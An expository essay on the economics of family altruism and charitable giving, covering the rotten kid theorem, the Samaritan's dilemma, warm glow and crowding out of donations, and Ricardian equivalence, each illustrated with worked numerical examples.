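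| | Bob's income | Carol's income | Tom's income | Family total | Each ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol does nothing | 100 | 20 | 20 | 140 | 46.67 |
| Carol gains 5, Tom loses 10 | 100 | 25 | 10 | 135 | 45 |
| Carol loses 5, Tom gains 10 | 100 | 15 | 30 | 145 | 48.33 |

If Carol takes the chance, her father evens things out again and she ends up with 45. She gains 5 in income but loses 6.67 in gifts, so she leaves Tom alone. For the same reason, she would give up 5 of her own income to get Tom 10.

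The argument also works when the shares are unequal. Let m be the family's total income, which depends on what everyone does. Bob decides who gets what after seeing everyone's income, and as long as he is giving something to each child, he can undo any change in how the total is divided. So the amount Carol has to spend depends only on m. If that amount rises with m, she wants m to be as large as possible. Even if Bob let her have only a fifth of the total, she would leave Tom alone, because a fifth of 140 is more than a fifth of 135.

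Becker also concluded that Bob's gifts insure the children. If Tom lost 10, all three would end up with 43.33, so Tom would bear only a third of the loss. It also makes no difference who in the family earns the money, because if 10 of Bob's income went to Carol instead, he would give her 10 less. Becker applied the same reasoning to charity and public debt. He also thought a family needs less love as a result, because if one member loves the others enough, they will act as if they loved everyone too.

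### When the gifts stop

The result no longer holds if Bob has only 10 to begin with. He would still like everyone to have the same, but he can't take money from his children and has no reason to give them any. Carol can go from 20 to 25 at Tom's expense and keep the gain. Tom is left with 10, as much as Bob has, so Bob still gives nothing.

Even when the father is rich, a selfish child may harm the family if she can take enough to stop needing his money. Suppose Bob has 100 again, and Carol can gain 40 by costing him 60. If she does, the family's income falls to 120, and an equal share would be 40. Carol already has 60, so Bob gives her nothing and gives Tom 10 of his remaining 40, which leaves Bob and Tom with 30 each. Carol would have had only 46.67 if she had acted for the good of the family. To exclude such cases, Bergstrom assumes that the parent would give money to every child whatever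 the children did.

The timing of Bob's gifts also matters. If he gives each child 26.67 at the start and nothing later, Carol can take her 5 at Tom's expense and finish with 51.67. *Samaritan versus rotten kid* (Dijkstra, 2007) credits this point to Jack Hirshleifer, who illustrated it in 1977 with King Lear. Lear gives his kingdom to his daughters before he finds out how they will treat him.

Pollak (2002) suggests in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics* that Bob could also get his way by moving first and making Carol a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The offer would state what she had to do and what she would get for it. It works only if Bob really would give her nothing if she refused, which is hard for a loving father. Pollak adds that in experiments people often reject ungenerous offers of this kind, even though accepting would make them richer.

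Carol's share must also grow with the family's income. This requires each child's welfare to be what economists call a normal good for the parent, something people want more of as they get richer. This condition might not hold. With 140, Bob might just be able to send Tom to an expensive school by giving him 60, which would leave 40 each for Bob and Carol. With 135, Bob might decide that he could not afford the school and share equally, which would give Carol 45. She would then gain by making the family poorer. Few parents probably behave like this over small sums, but a single large expense can have this effect.

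### Time off, savings and moving house

The remaining assumption, that people care only about money, is the hardest to accept. Bergstrom's *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989) gives examples in which the theorem fails without it.

One of the problems is leisure. Suppose Carol's 20 is a wage, and she could stay at home instead. Free time makes money more enjoyable, so her private utility equals her money if she works and 1.2 times her money if she doesn't. If she works, her private utility is 46.67. If she stays at home, the family's income falls to 120, Bob gives everyone 40, and her private utility is 48. She therefore stays at home, although she would work if she had no father to support her.

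All three could have done better. If Carol had worked and Bob had let her keep 49, he and Tom would have had 45.50 each instead of 40. But Carol knows that once she has earned the money, Bob will prefer to share it equally.

Savings cause a similar problem, as Assar Lindbeck and Jörgen Weibull showed in 1988 and Neil Bruce and Michael Waldman in 1990. Suppose Carol has 60 this year and no income next year. Bob will have 60 next year and will share equally whatever the two of them have then, so Carol gets back only half of anything she saves. If her private utility is this year's spending multiplied by next year's, her best plan is to spend all 60 now and live on 30 from her father next year.

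If she had saved 15 and Bob had given her 27, she would have had 45 this year and 42 next year, and he would have had 33 instead of 30. Both would have gained. But Bob would have given her only 22.50, because that would have made them equal, and she would have regretted saving. If he gave her the money this year instead, she would plan sensibly, but Bruce and Waldman pointed out that he would have no gifts left next year to keep her considerate.

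According to Bergstrom, Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak found that the theorem fails dramatically in all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to move or to have a child. For example, Alice and Bob might have 100 between them, or 120 if she took a job in a distant city. She would miss her friends there, and each unit of money would be worth a fifth less to her. If Bob always splits the money equally, she has 50 if they stay and the equivalent of 48 if they go, so she turns the job down. She would be happy to go if she got 65 of the 120, and Bob would still have 55. But he would have no reason to give her that much after the move, and she can't make part of the move first to see whether he would.

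### When can a family agree on a total?

Becker gave the example of a husband who reads in bed while his wife is trying to sleep, and thought that each would take the other's loss fully into account. Pollak describes how Bergstrom tested this by letting the wife secretly have the light disconnected. Whether she does depends on how reading and sleep combine with money.

Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 to share, and Bob again divides it to maximise the product of their private utilities. If reading adds 25 to his private utility and lost sleep takes 5 from hers, he gives her 65 when the light is on and keeps 35. Each then has a private utility of 60. With the light off, each would have 50, so Alice leaves the light on.

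Suppose reading makes each unit of Bob's money worth 50% more to him, and tiredness makes each unit of Alice's worth 10% less to her. Bob splits the money equally whether the light is on or off. Alice's private utility is 45 with the light on and 50 with it off, so she has it disconnected, and Bob's private utility falls from 75 to 50. Both would have been better off if he had kept his light and given her 56 of the 100 units.

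Bergstrom calls the condition that separates these cases conditional transferable utility. The private utility of each person who shares the money must have the form

uᵢ = A(a) × xᵢ + Bᵢ(a)

Here a lists what everyone in the family does, and xᵢ is the money that person i ends up with. A(a) is what a unit of money is worth, which may depend on what people do but must be the same for everyone. Bᵢ(a) is whatever else person i gets from those activities, good or bad. Adding up everyone's private utility gives

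total = A(a) × m(a) + B₁(a) + B₂(a) + … + Bₙ(a)

where m(a) is the family's income. A unit of money taken from one person and given to another moves the same amount of utility, so Bob can divide this total as he likes, just as he divided the family's income before. If he gives everyone more when the total is larger, everyone wants it to be as large as possible.

The condition allows people to annoy one another. Tom's drumming can bother the whole family, as long as the amount of money that would make up for it doesn't depend on how rich they are. But a child must not be able to reduce the amount of utility a parent gives up to make that child happier. Alice did this by turning off the light, which lowered the utility Bob gave up for each unit he gave her from 1.67 units to one.

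Bergstrom proved that the condition is in general necessary as well as sufficient. When it is violated, a selfish child will fail to act for the family's good under some parents' preferences and some ways of earning money, though not necessarily in every family.

### Ways around the condition

Bergstrom's formula implies that an extra unit of money is worth as much to a rich child as to a poor one. *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (Gugl and Leroux, 2015) relaxes this by letting each child's utility be, for instance, the square root or logarithm of Bergstrom's expression, so that money matters less to a child who already has a lot.

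In return, they need a further assumption about the parent. If making Carol better off becomes more expensive, Bob must want to do more for Tom, setting aside the effect of Bob himself being worse off. A parent meets this requirement if his utility adds up a separate term for each child, and each term rises more slowly as that child does better. But the examples with leisure and the light still fail, because almost transferable utility changes only the scale of the children's utilities, not how the children rank outcomes.

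Richard Cornes and Emilson Silva found a different exception in 1999. In their model, each child spends some money on something the whole family enjoys, such as a garden, and the parent then redistributes what is left. Each unit spent on the garden leaves one less to share, whoever spent it. Each child therefore cares only about the family's total spending on the garden, and pays until a slightly bigger garden would no longer be worth it. If all the children are at that point, the parent is satisfied too, even if their utilities are not transferable.

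The children may want gardens of different sizes. The child who wants the largest one then pays for all of it, while the others already think it is too big. Pierre-André Chiappori and Iván Werning objected in 2002 that the result depends on an outcome in which every child contributes, and that in general no such outcome exists. Dijkstra shows that the exception also disappears if the parent has some private utility at stake.

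*Rotten Spouses, Family Transfers and Public Goods* (Cremer and Roeder, 2014) extends the idea to a married couple who each have a parent with money to leave. Each spouse divides their time between a job, housework and visits to their own parent, and the parents then choose their bequests so that parent and child can spend the same amount. A visit therefore raises the bequest by half of the wages the child gave up plus half of what the visit was worth to the parent, so a selfish child visits exactly when the visit is worth more to the parent than the lost wages. For example, if an hour's visit costs 20 in wages and is worth 30 to the parent, the bequest rises by 25 and the child gains 5. If it is worth only 10, the bequest rises by 15 and the child loses 5.

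If the spouses have the same wage and their parents' wealth is not too different, they also do the right amount of housework, and all four people end up with the same amount to spend. If their wages differ, only the lower-paid spouse should do the housework, and the couple almost never gets it exactly right.

Cremer and Roeder think the restrictions don't seriously undermine Becker's insight, since the prospect of a bequest produces some cooperation even where the outcome is inefficient. Pollak doubts the theorem's relevance because he finds Becker's assumptions too restrictive. Becker later listed the main ones: people can buy and sell all goods, there is only one period, and parents give to their children and choose after the children do. He also ruled out bargaining, commitments and threats. Pollak suspects that Becker drew up the list to exclude his critics' counterexamples. The leisure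 example supports Pollak's doubts, because the prospect of a gift made Carol behave worse than she would have without one.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

Carol's decision to stay at home is an instance of the Samaritan's dilemma, which James Buchanan described in 1975. A charitable person wants to help someone in need, but the prospect of help gives the recipient a reason to stay in need.

The remedy is for Bob to give first. If he gives Carol 26.67 before she decides whether to work, and will give her nothing more, she has 46.67 if she works and the equivalent of 32 if she stays at home, so she works. The opposite advice, that Bob should give last, is right for Carol's other temptation.

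| What Carol could do | If Bob gives first | If Bob gives last |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 5 by costing Tom 10 | She does it | She refrains |
| Give up her wage of 20 for free time | She works | She stays at home |

Dijkstra works out when each order of moves gives the altruist the outcome she likes best, whatever her exact preferences. Giving first succeeds if and only if, at that outcome, a small change in what a selfish person does has no net effect on anyone else. The selfish person then bears all the consequences of the choice and has no reason to choose badly. Giving last succeeds if and only if selfish people can't change how much the altruist must give up to make them better off. This generalises Bergstrom's condition to cases where the altruist gives something other than money.

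Some choices fail both tests. If Carol could help in Tom's shop without pay, she would have no reason to do it once she had her money. If Bob waited to give her the money, she might still do too little, because it takes less money to please her when she has free time. An earlier version of the paper, *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* (2002), adds that if an altruist who gives last doesn't get her favourite outcome, everyone could have been better off.

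Giving first works only if Bob can refuse to give more later, and he may not be able to. If Carol leaves her job and has 26.67 when he has 46.67, he will want to give her more, and if she expects this, she will leave the job. Dijkstra points out that a government that cares about its citizens is in the same position. Where the Samaritan's dilemma applies, the government has to commit to a policy in advance, but under the conditions of the rotten kid theorem it can safely wait to see what people do.

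So far Bob has cared only about where the money ends up. He may also mind that Carol is nice to Tom only because she expects to be paid for it. In *Rotten Kids with Bad Intentions*, Netzer and Schmutzler study an altruist who responds to the other person's intentions rather than the outcome. They show that the two treat each other unkindly in any equilibrium, and that in a large class of two-stage games this prevents an efficient outcome. The outcome is still generally more efficient than if both players were selfish.

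### Animals and real families

Bergstrom recounts that biologists have had much the same argument about animals. Richard Alexander claimed in 1974 that natural selection favours offspring who act for the reproductive success of the whole family. Richard Dawkins objected that, according to William Hamilton's theory of kin selection, an animal should value a sibling's reproductive success only half as much as its own. A chick would then take food worth 6 to itself even if its sibling lost 10 as a result. Alexander conceded the point but replied that parents are bigger and stronger, and can impose their will.

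Carl and Theodore Bergstrom later built a model in which either side can be right. One gene controls how an animal behaves when it is young, and another controls how it behaves as a parent. If the two genes are usually inherited together, the young tend to serve their parents' genetic interest. If reproduction often separates them, some of the young can blackmail their parents into giving them more than their share.

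The theorem has been tested directly in humans at least once. In *Free-Riding and the Provision of Public Goods in the Family*, Peters, Ünür and colleagues (2004) had parents and children play a laboratory game in which they could contribute to a public good, either with their families or with strangers. If the theorem held, children in family groups would have contributed whatever maximized the family's earnings, since they could expect their parents to make up for any sacrifice. Both parents and children contributed more with their families than with strangers, but the children gave less than the theorem predicts. This counts against the theorem as a description of these children, though it doesn't show which assumption failed. For example, a child might reasonably doubt that their parents would adjust their pocket money to make up for what they gave in an experiment.

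Pollak argues that we can't test directly whether families are efficient, but we can test whether they pool their income. If Becker's model describes a married couple, it shouldn't matter which spouse receives the money. Pollak concludes that the evidence is against Becker. In Brazil, for example, Duncan Thomas found in 1990 that a mother's unearned income had nearly twenty times as large an effect on her children's chances of survival as a father's. In Canada, Martin Browning and his colleagues found that families spent a larger share of their budget on women's clothes when the wife earned a larger share of the income.

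These studies do not settle whether the theorem is true. Mothers with their own income may differ from other mothers in ways that also help their children. And Becker predicted pooling only where one spouse gives money to the other, while a couple who keep their money separate are in the same position as the family in which Bob had only 10. But if this second explanation accounts for the findings, the theorem applies to fewer families than Becker supposed.

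## Do people give for the recipient's sake or for the sake of giving?

When 10 of Bob's income went to Carol instead, he gave her 10 less because he cared about how much she ended up with, not where it came from. Economists call such a donor a pure altruist. Other donors also get satisfaction from giving something themselves, which economists call warm glow. The two kinds of donor respond differently when someone else helps the recipient, so economists have used that response to study why people give.

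Both motives appear in a utility function that James Andreoni proposed in *Giving with Impure Altruism* (1989) and developed in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990):

U(x, G, g)

Here x is what the donor keeps, g is her own gift, and G is the total that everyone gives, including her. Her gift therefore counts twice, once as part of the total and once by itself. A pure altruist cares only about x and G, while someone who cares only about x and g gives purely for the warm glow. Andreoni calls a donor with both motives an impure altruist. "Warm glow" is a loose label, since in his 1990 article Andreoni also mentions social pressure, guilt and sympathy as reasons for giving.

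### A dollar of tax for a dollar of gifts

Suppose a child has lost her books in a fire. Alice has $46 and can spend any part of it on new ones, and a foundation has already given $4. If Alice is a pure altruist, she doesn't care whose money buys the books, so she can treat her money and the foundation's as a single $50 budget. If she gives equal weight to the logarithms of her own consumption, x, and the total spent on books, G, she wants $25 to go on books, so she adds $21 to the foundation's $4.

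Now the government takes $6 from Alice in a fixed tax and spends it on books for the child. Alice has $40 left and others have given $10, so the total is still $50. She still wants the child to have $25 worth of books, so she cuts her gift to $15. The tax has crowded out her giving dollar for dollar, and the child has gained nothing.

If Alice gives only for the warm glow, with equal weight on the logarithms of x and g, she gives half of whatever she has. After the $6 tax, her gift falls from $23 to $20, and total spending on the child's books rises from $27 to $30. Alice gives less only because the tax has made her poorer. If the extra $6 had come from somebody else, she would not have changed her gift.

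*Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity* (Warr, 1982) applied the argument for pure altruists to public aid. Such aid achieves no net transfer until it has driven private gifts to zero, unless the state changes the incentive to give, for instance with a subsidy. *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (Warr, 1983) extended the result to transfers between donors to a public good, which is something everyone can enjoy at once, such as a village library. Suppose Alice and Bob each have 60, and each wants to keep exactly as much as the library gets in total. They each give 20, which leaves each of them with 40 and gives the library 40. If 10 of Alice's income goes to Bob, she gives 10 and he gives 30, so Alice, Bob and the library still have 40 each.

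The proof doesn't require Alice and Bob to have the same tastes. At given prices, how much each donor keeps depends only on the total the library gets. What all the donors keep plus what the library gets must equal their combined income. That equation determines the library's total, however the income is divided.

Warr's result requires that everyone who loses money already gives at least that much. If Alice loses 30, she can't cut her gift of 20 by 30. She stops giving, Bob gives 45 of his 90, and the library receives 5 more than before. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) studies cases like this, where a transfer changes who gives. Warr's proof also covers only one privately funded public good at a time.

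These results imply that pure altruists give very little to a cause with many donors. With 99 people like Alice and Bob, each would give only 0.6. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, notes that in this model the share of people who give anything shrinks towards zero as the economy grows, which is hard to reconcile with the American Red Cross's many donors. Adding warm glow to the model avoids this problem and makes total giving depend on how income is distributed. If $6 moves from a donor who gives half her income for the glow to a pure altruist with Alice's tastes, the first cuts her gift by $3 and the second gives $4.50 more.

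### What happens when others give

Field studies have mostly found little crowding out. Andreoni cites estimates of 5% to 28% for charitable gifts, while other studies have found about 50%, or that public money attracts private gifts. These results count against pure altruism as a description of what happens, but they are weaker evidence about motives, because donors may not know what the government spends and charities may do less fundraising once they have a grant. *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* shows that even without warm glow, crowding out can be above or below one for one if people don't know each other's incomes.

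Andreoni therefore ran a laboratory experiment with 108 economics students. In groups of three, they each decided how many of their seven tokens to put into a common fund that paid everybody. A selfish player did best by putting in three tokens if the others each put in three, but if all three put in the same amount, they earned the most at six tokens each. In some sessions, a "tax" first moved two of each player's tokens into the fund, so selfish players would have added only one more, for the same total of three.

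The untaxed students contributed 2.78 tokens on average and the taxed ones 3.35, including the tax. The two-token tax raised contributions by 0.57 tokens, so it crowded out voluntary giving equal to 71.5% of the tax. Part of the difference may be because taxed students couldn't contribute fewer than two tokens, which untaxed students did 16% of the time. But taxed students also contributed four or more tokens in 39% of rounds, compared with 26% for untaxed students, and the minimum doesn't explain that. Andreoni thinks students may have enjoyed contributing, but also suggests that the tax reassured them that others couldn't completely exploit their generosity.

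Later laboratory estimates range from no crowding out to complete crowding out. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports an experiment in which moving income between group members left the total contribution unchanged, as Warr predicted, although individuals adjusted their contributions less than the theory implies.

The way a contribution is described can affect how much people give. Catherine Eckel, Philip Grossman and Rachel Johnston gave subjects either $18 with $2 for a charity, or $15 with $5 for the charity. The extra $3 for the charity reduced gifts by the same amount when it was presented as a tax on the subject's own $20, but did not reduce them when the researchers simply announced the two amounts. A pure altruist should have reacted the same way to both descriptions. One explanation is that people get some of the warm glow of giving from a tax if they notice paying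 it.

Crumpler and Grossman (2008), in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, removed the altruistic reason to give. Students each chose a charity, which would receive $10 from the experimenter. They then got $10 of their own and could pass any of it to the charity, but the experimenter's payment would fall by the same amount, so the charity would receive $10 whatever they did. (In one session, all these amounts were $15.) A pure altruist would have kept everything. Of the 102 students who showed that they understood the arrangement, 57% gave something, and the average gift was about 21% of their money. In comparable experiments where gifts did increase the charity's total, people gave 30% to 50%.

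Warm glow may not explain all of that 21%. A gift saved the experimenter money, and some students may have given for that reason or because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. Also, students who misunderstood the instructions could err only by giving. In the first two sessions, 77% of the students who understood the rules gave something. In later sessions, which added a short quiz before the decision, 51% did. The quiz may have removed some remaining confusion, though the later sessions also dropped the option of being named to the charity as a donor.

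### Why crowding out depends on the level

We can't infer how strong the two motives are from a single measurement of crowding out, because an impure altruist's response depends on how much others have already given. The table shows Alice's gift before and after the $6 tax that goes towards the books. In each row, she puts a weight of ½ on the logarithm of what she keeps and splits the other ½ between the logarithm of the total and the logarithm of her own gift.

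| Alice's motives | Others have given $4 | Others have given $28 | Others have given millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only (½) | $21 → $15 | $9 → $3 | $0 → $0 |
| Total (0.4) and own gift (0.1) | $21.46 → $16.43 | $14.87 → $11.46 | $7.67 → $6.67 |
| Own gift only (½) | $23 → $20 | $23 → $20 | $23 → $20 |

In the middle row, each dollar of tax reduces Alice's gift by 84 cents if others have given $4, by 57 cents if they have given $28, and by 17 cents if they have given millions. Her preferences are the same in all three cases, but another book matters less when the child already has more, while the warm glow from Alice's own gift doesn't diminish. This may be why crowding out is usually smaller in field studies than in the laboratory. Big charities already receive so much from others that people give to them mostly for the warm glow, even if they care a great deal about the cause.

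In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) tested this prediction with gifts to real children. They paired each of 85 students in Pittsburgh with a different child whose home had suffered a serious fire. The Red Cross would give the child books bought with the student's gift and a fixed donation from a foundation. The students knew that nobody else was giving the child books, so each student's gift determined the total. Each student made six decisions with different amounts, and the experimenters carried out one of them.

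When the foundation's donation rose from $4 to $10 and the student's own money fell from $46 to $40, gifts fell by 97 cents for each extra dollar from the foundation. When the donation rose from $28 to $34 and the student lost the same $6, gifts fell by 82 cents per dollar. An experimenter would have concluded from the first change alone that the students were pure altruists, and from the second alone that they were not. The evidence that crowding out fell is fairly weak, since a fall this large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time if crowding out had not really changed. The evidence for a fall is stronger when the student's own money stayed at $40. An extra dollar from the foundation then reduced gifts by 64 cents at the low level and 42 cents at the high one. Donors who gave only for the glow would not have changed their gifts at all.

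Using the same type of utility function as in the table, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues estimated that the typical student puts a weight of 0.594 on the total and only 0.021 on their own gift. When they estimated the weights for each student separately, they found 37 pure altruists, 33 students with both motives and eight who gave only for the warm glow. The other seven nearly always gave everything or nothing, so the researchers could not estimate their motives.

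In an earlier version of the paper, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014) attribute about 4% to 6% of gifts to warm glow assuming every student has the typical weights, but 22% to 33% assuming each has their own. Most students felt little warm glow, but a few felt a lot and gave generously because of it.

These results are hard to reconcile with Crumpler and Grossman's. If the charity's total is fixed, a donor with the typical weights should give about 5% of her money, not 21%. The separate estimates imply an average of at least 12%, which is closer. Confusion or a wish to help the experimenter may explain some of the remaining difference. The charitable causes also differed, and altruism is unusually likely to affect giving when the recipient is a child who will get no other books. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues don't claim that people give to every kind of charity for the same reasons.

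### Sympathy and commitment

In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen divided concern for others differently, into sympathy and commitment. If hearing about torture makes you feel ill, your concern is sympathy, because the victim's suffering lowers your own welfare. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. Someone acting from commitment may choose an option that she expects to leave her worse off than another available option.

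Sen illustrates this with two boys, A and B, who find a large apple and a small one. A lets B choose and is annoyed when B takes the large one. B asks which one A would have taken. A says the small one, and B replies that A has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. The reply would be fair if A would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because he would have enjoyed seeing B eat the large one, but not if he would have chosen it only because he thought it was the right thing to do.

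A utility function can represent a dutiful person's choices as well as anyone's, but it is harder to interpret. Economists often treat the term for the total as pleasure in the recipient's good fortune and the term for the gift as pleasure in giving, though a dutiful donor may feel neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that a desire to do one's duty is neither self-interested nor a desire for another person's well-being, so people who act on it are neither egoists nor altruists in the usual philosophical sense.

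Crowding-out experiments show whether donors respond to the result of giving or to their own part in it, but not whether either one makes them happier. Someone who gives out of duty can behave just like someone who gives for satisfaction. Suppose Alice thinks everyone should give a tenth of their income. She gives $4.60 out of $46 and $4 out of $40, whatever others do, exactly as if she gave only for the warm glow and put a weight of 0.1 on it. If she thinks instead that the child must have $25 worth of books and that she must provide whatever others don't, she cuts her gift by a dollar for each dollar others give, as a pure altruist would.

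### Should warm glow count as welfare?

Economists normally count whatever people are willing to pay for, which is a reason to count the pleasure of giving. Crumpler and Grossman's students voluntarily gave up about a fifth of their money for gifts that made no difference to the charity. It seems arbitrary to count the pleasure of a cinema ticket but not that of a donation. A government that replaces gifts with taxes may also deprive donors of this pleasure, even if the recipients get just as much.

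A donor's choices don't show how much pleasure she gets from giving. Suppose Alice is at home with a private utility of 10 when a collector rings the bell. If she refuses to give, guilt will lower her utility to 7. If she gives $5, it will fall to 9. She gives, and an economist might infer that giving is worth 2 to her. That is correct compared with refusing, but the visit has still left her worse off by 1. If warm glow is partly relief from guilt or social pressure, counting all of it as a benefit would imply that people gain from being asked even when the request leaves them worse off.

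Counting the pleasure of giving as welfare could also make need look beneficial. If parents enjoy giving to their children's school, a government could cut the school's budget, let them make up the difference, and record a gain in welfare. By the same accounting, if Alice and Bob each give the other $10, they have as much money as before plus the glow from two gifts, and they would be better off still if each gave $1,000. This is partly plausible, since people do enjoy exchanging presents of about equal value, but few would say that the pleasure grows with the amount in that way.

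In the terms used for Alice and Bob, a warm glow that is a pleasant feeling belongs in private utility, since it is part of how well the donor is doing. A duty belongs only in total utility, because it affects her choices without necessarily improving her life. So there is a good argument for counting the feeling, but the weight on g in an estimated utility function doesn't measure it, because the weight may include guilt, duty or habit. The same problem arises when surveys ask people what they would pay for something like a cleaner river. *The Economics of Warm Glow* (Nunes and Onofri, 2004) discusses it in connection with critics who want to exclude such answers from cost-benefit analysis.

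### Gifts without a regress

Warm glow doesn't create the circularity that arises when two people care about each other's total utility. It depends on the size of the donor's own gift, which is an amount of money and not somebody else's state of mind. Let h₁ and h₂ be the glow that Alice and Bob get from their gifts. If they also care about each other's total utility, with weights a and b, then

U₁ = (v₁ + h₁ + a(v₂ + h₂))/(1 − ab)

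where v₁ and v₂ now stand for private utility apart from the glow. The condition for coherence still depends only on a and b. Alice may have a reason to accept a jumper she will never wear, because Bob enjoyed giving it to her and she cares about that, but the calculation ends there. The loop would become longer only if Bob's glow depended on how pleased Alice was, since her total utility would then enter his by a second route.

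Giving for the warm glow can also direct help to people who need it less. Suppose Alice has $20 to give and knows of two children, one with $4 worth of books and one with $28. If she cares equally about both and wants each to have enough, she gives it all to the first. If she gives only for the glow, she has no reason to prefer either child and may choose the one with the nicer photograph. The students who gave in Crumpler and Grossman's experiment were in effect giving to the experimenter. They could have increased what the charity received by keeping the money and sending it there afterwards.

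Yet warm glow can also lead donors to help people whom pure altruists would leave without help. The two donors with one unit each gave nothing to a third person because each valued a unit given to that person at only two thirds of a unit kept. If each also gets a glow worth 0.4 from giving a unit away, giving it is worth 1.07, more than the 1 from keeping it, so both give. Even without counting the glow, each donor's utility is then 1.33 instead of 1, and the third person has two units instead of none.

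## Do generations that care about their descendants agree on a plan?

Generations can agree on a plan if each one cares directly only about its own children. Robert Barro assumed this in a 1974 article on government debt. Let v₀ and U₀ be a parent's private and total utility, v₁ and U₁ the child's, v₂ and U₂ the grandchild's, and so on. Then

U₀ = v₀ + δU₁

where δ is the parent's caring weight on the child. The child feels the same way about the next generation, so U₁ = v₁ + δU₂. Substituting this into the first equation, and repeating the step for every later generation, gives

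U₀ = v₀ + δv₁ + δ²v₂ + δ³v₃ + …

Each generation cares only about later ones, so there is no loop, but the sum has infinitely many terms. It is finite if δ is below one and private utilities are bounded.

If δ is 0.5, the parent's weights on each generation's private utility, starting with her own, are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. She values a unit of private utility for the grandchild half as much as a unit for the child. The child makes the same comparison between herself and her own child, so when her turn comes she will want to carry out her parent's plan. The family behaves like one person who lives forever and has a constant discount factor of δ.

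### Why government debt might not matter

Suppose a parent has 120, her child will have 30, and there are no later generations. Each person's private utility is the logarithm of what they spend, δ is 0.5, and money earns no interest. The parent wants to spend twice as much as the child, so she spends 100 and leaves a bequest of 20, which brings the child's total to 50.

Now the government cuts the parent's taxes by 10, borrows the money, and taxes the child 10 to repay the loan. The parent has 130 and the child 20. The family still has 150, so the parent still spends 100 and raises her bequest to 30. Economists call this result Ricardian equivalence, after David Ricardo. Interest doesn't change it, because the bequest earns the same interest that the government pays on the loan. The result also holds if the government taxes the great-grandchildren instead, since each generation can pass the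 10 on. A state pension that taxes the child to pay the parent doesn't change what either of them spends, for the same reason.

The argument holds only if the parent leaves a bequest she can adjust. If she has 80 and the child will have 70, she would still like to spend 100, but she can't leave a negative bequest, so she spends 80. A tax cut of 10 at the child's expense lets her spend 90, and she does. Warr's result about donors had the same limit.

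### If everyone is related to everyone

In Barro's model, each person has one parent and one child. Bernheim and Bagwell (1988), in *Is Everything Neutral?*, asked what happens when people marry. Suppose Bob's daughter Carol marries Ruth's son, and both Bob and Ruth give the couple money. If the government takes 10 from Bob and gives it to Ruth, Bob can give the couple 10 less and Ruth 10 more, leaving everyone's own spending unchanged. The couple play the same role as the library that Alice and Bob both paid for.

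The same reasoning covers taxes that would normally change behaviour. Suppose the government takes 10 from Bob for every day he works and gives it to Ruth. Ruth passes the 10 on to the couple and Bob gives them 10 less, so a day's work is worth as much to him as before. If Ruth is Bob's employer, cutting his wage by 10 is also a transfer from him to her, and it has no effect either. For this to hold, Ruth must know how much he works. Bernheim and Bagwell claim only that the tax makes no difference. They stress that Bob may still work too little or too much, as Carol did when she stayed at home.

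Bob and Ruth are in-laws, but most taxpayers are connected too. If every couple has two children and all of them marry, each couple shares children with two other couples, grandchildren with eight more and great-grandchildren with another 32. Those couples are connected to others in turn. Using a theorem about random networks, Bernheim and Bagwell calculate that in a population of 25 million couples, links through children and grandchildren would leave only about 1,100 couples outside the main network. They put the share connected through children alone at over 86%. (That is a little high, because it leaves out only couples with no links at all. In a random network with two links per couple on average, about 80% belong to the largest group.)

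If all these links carried gifts, the government could not redistribute money between strangers, no tax would discourage anyone from working, and prices would not affect who got what. Bernheim and Bagwell intend these conclusions as a reductio of the two premises behind Ricardian equivalence, which are that parents and children are connected by gifts and that they care about what the gifts achieve, not about giving them. The second premise would be false if people also enjoyed the act of giving, which economists call warm glow.

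Defenders of the model might say that it is only an approximation and that people notice short family chains but not long ones. Bernheim and Bagwell reply that even Ricardian equivalence requires people to understand the long chains. Suppose the government gives every couple $10 and charges every couple in the next generation $10. A couple with two married children gains $10, while their children's households lose $20 between them. To cancel the policy, the couple must count on each child's parents-in-law to cover half of that household's bill. Those in-laws must in turn count on their other child's in-laws, and so on through the whole network. This reply seems weaker than the reductio itself, because when everyone gets the same tax cut, each couple could save it and split it between their children, but no such habit would cancel a transfer between strangers.

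The model also becomes inconsistent in a large population. Suppose everyone in the middle of three generations is giving money to their children. If a grandmother leaves her son $1,000, he gives his children more, their other grandparents give them less, and the adjustments spread the money over the whole network of families until her son has almost none of it. She can foresee this, so she leaves him nothing, which breaks the chain of gifts between generations.

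A simpler test of the premises is to ask whether someone would rather win $1,000 in a lottery or hear that a sister had won it. If their parents give money to both of them and adjust their gifts to offset the difference, it shouldn't matter who wins. Bernheim and Bagwell suspect that most people would rather win the money themselves.

### What parents actually pass on

In the example with 120 and 30, the bequest is a third of the parent's money minus two thirds of the child's. Moving a dollar from the child to the parent therefore raises the bequest by one dollar: a third of a dollar because the parent has more, and two thirds because the child has less. Different preferences would change these fractions, but they would still add up to one.

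In *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers* (1997), Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff tested this with survey data on American families. They looked at parents already giving money to a child, so the results can't be due to parents who had no gift to adjust. Moving a dollar of income from the child to the parents raised the gift by less than 13 cents.

These gifts came from living parents, who may have planned to even things out in their wills. Altonji and Villanueva include bequests in *The Marginal Propensity to Spend on Adult Children*, and estimate that parents give their children about 2 cents of an extra dollar of lifetime resources while alive and leave them another 2 to 3 cents at death. The parent in the example would pass on 33 cents. Parents may still love their children very much, but they don't seem to adjust their gifts nearly enough to cancel out government debt.

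### When concern reaches past the child

In Barro's model, parents care about their grandchildren only through their children. Suppose instead that Bob cares directly about both his daughter Carol and her daughter Nell. He gives Carol's total utility a weight of 0.5 and Nell's a weight of 0.2, and every later generation gives the same weights to its own children and grandchildren.

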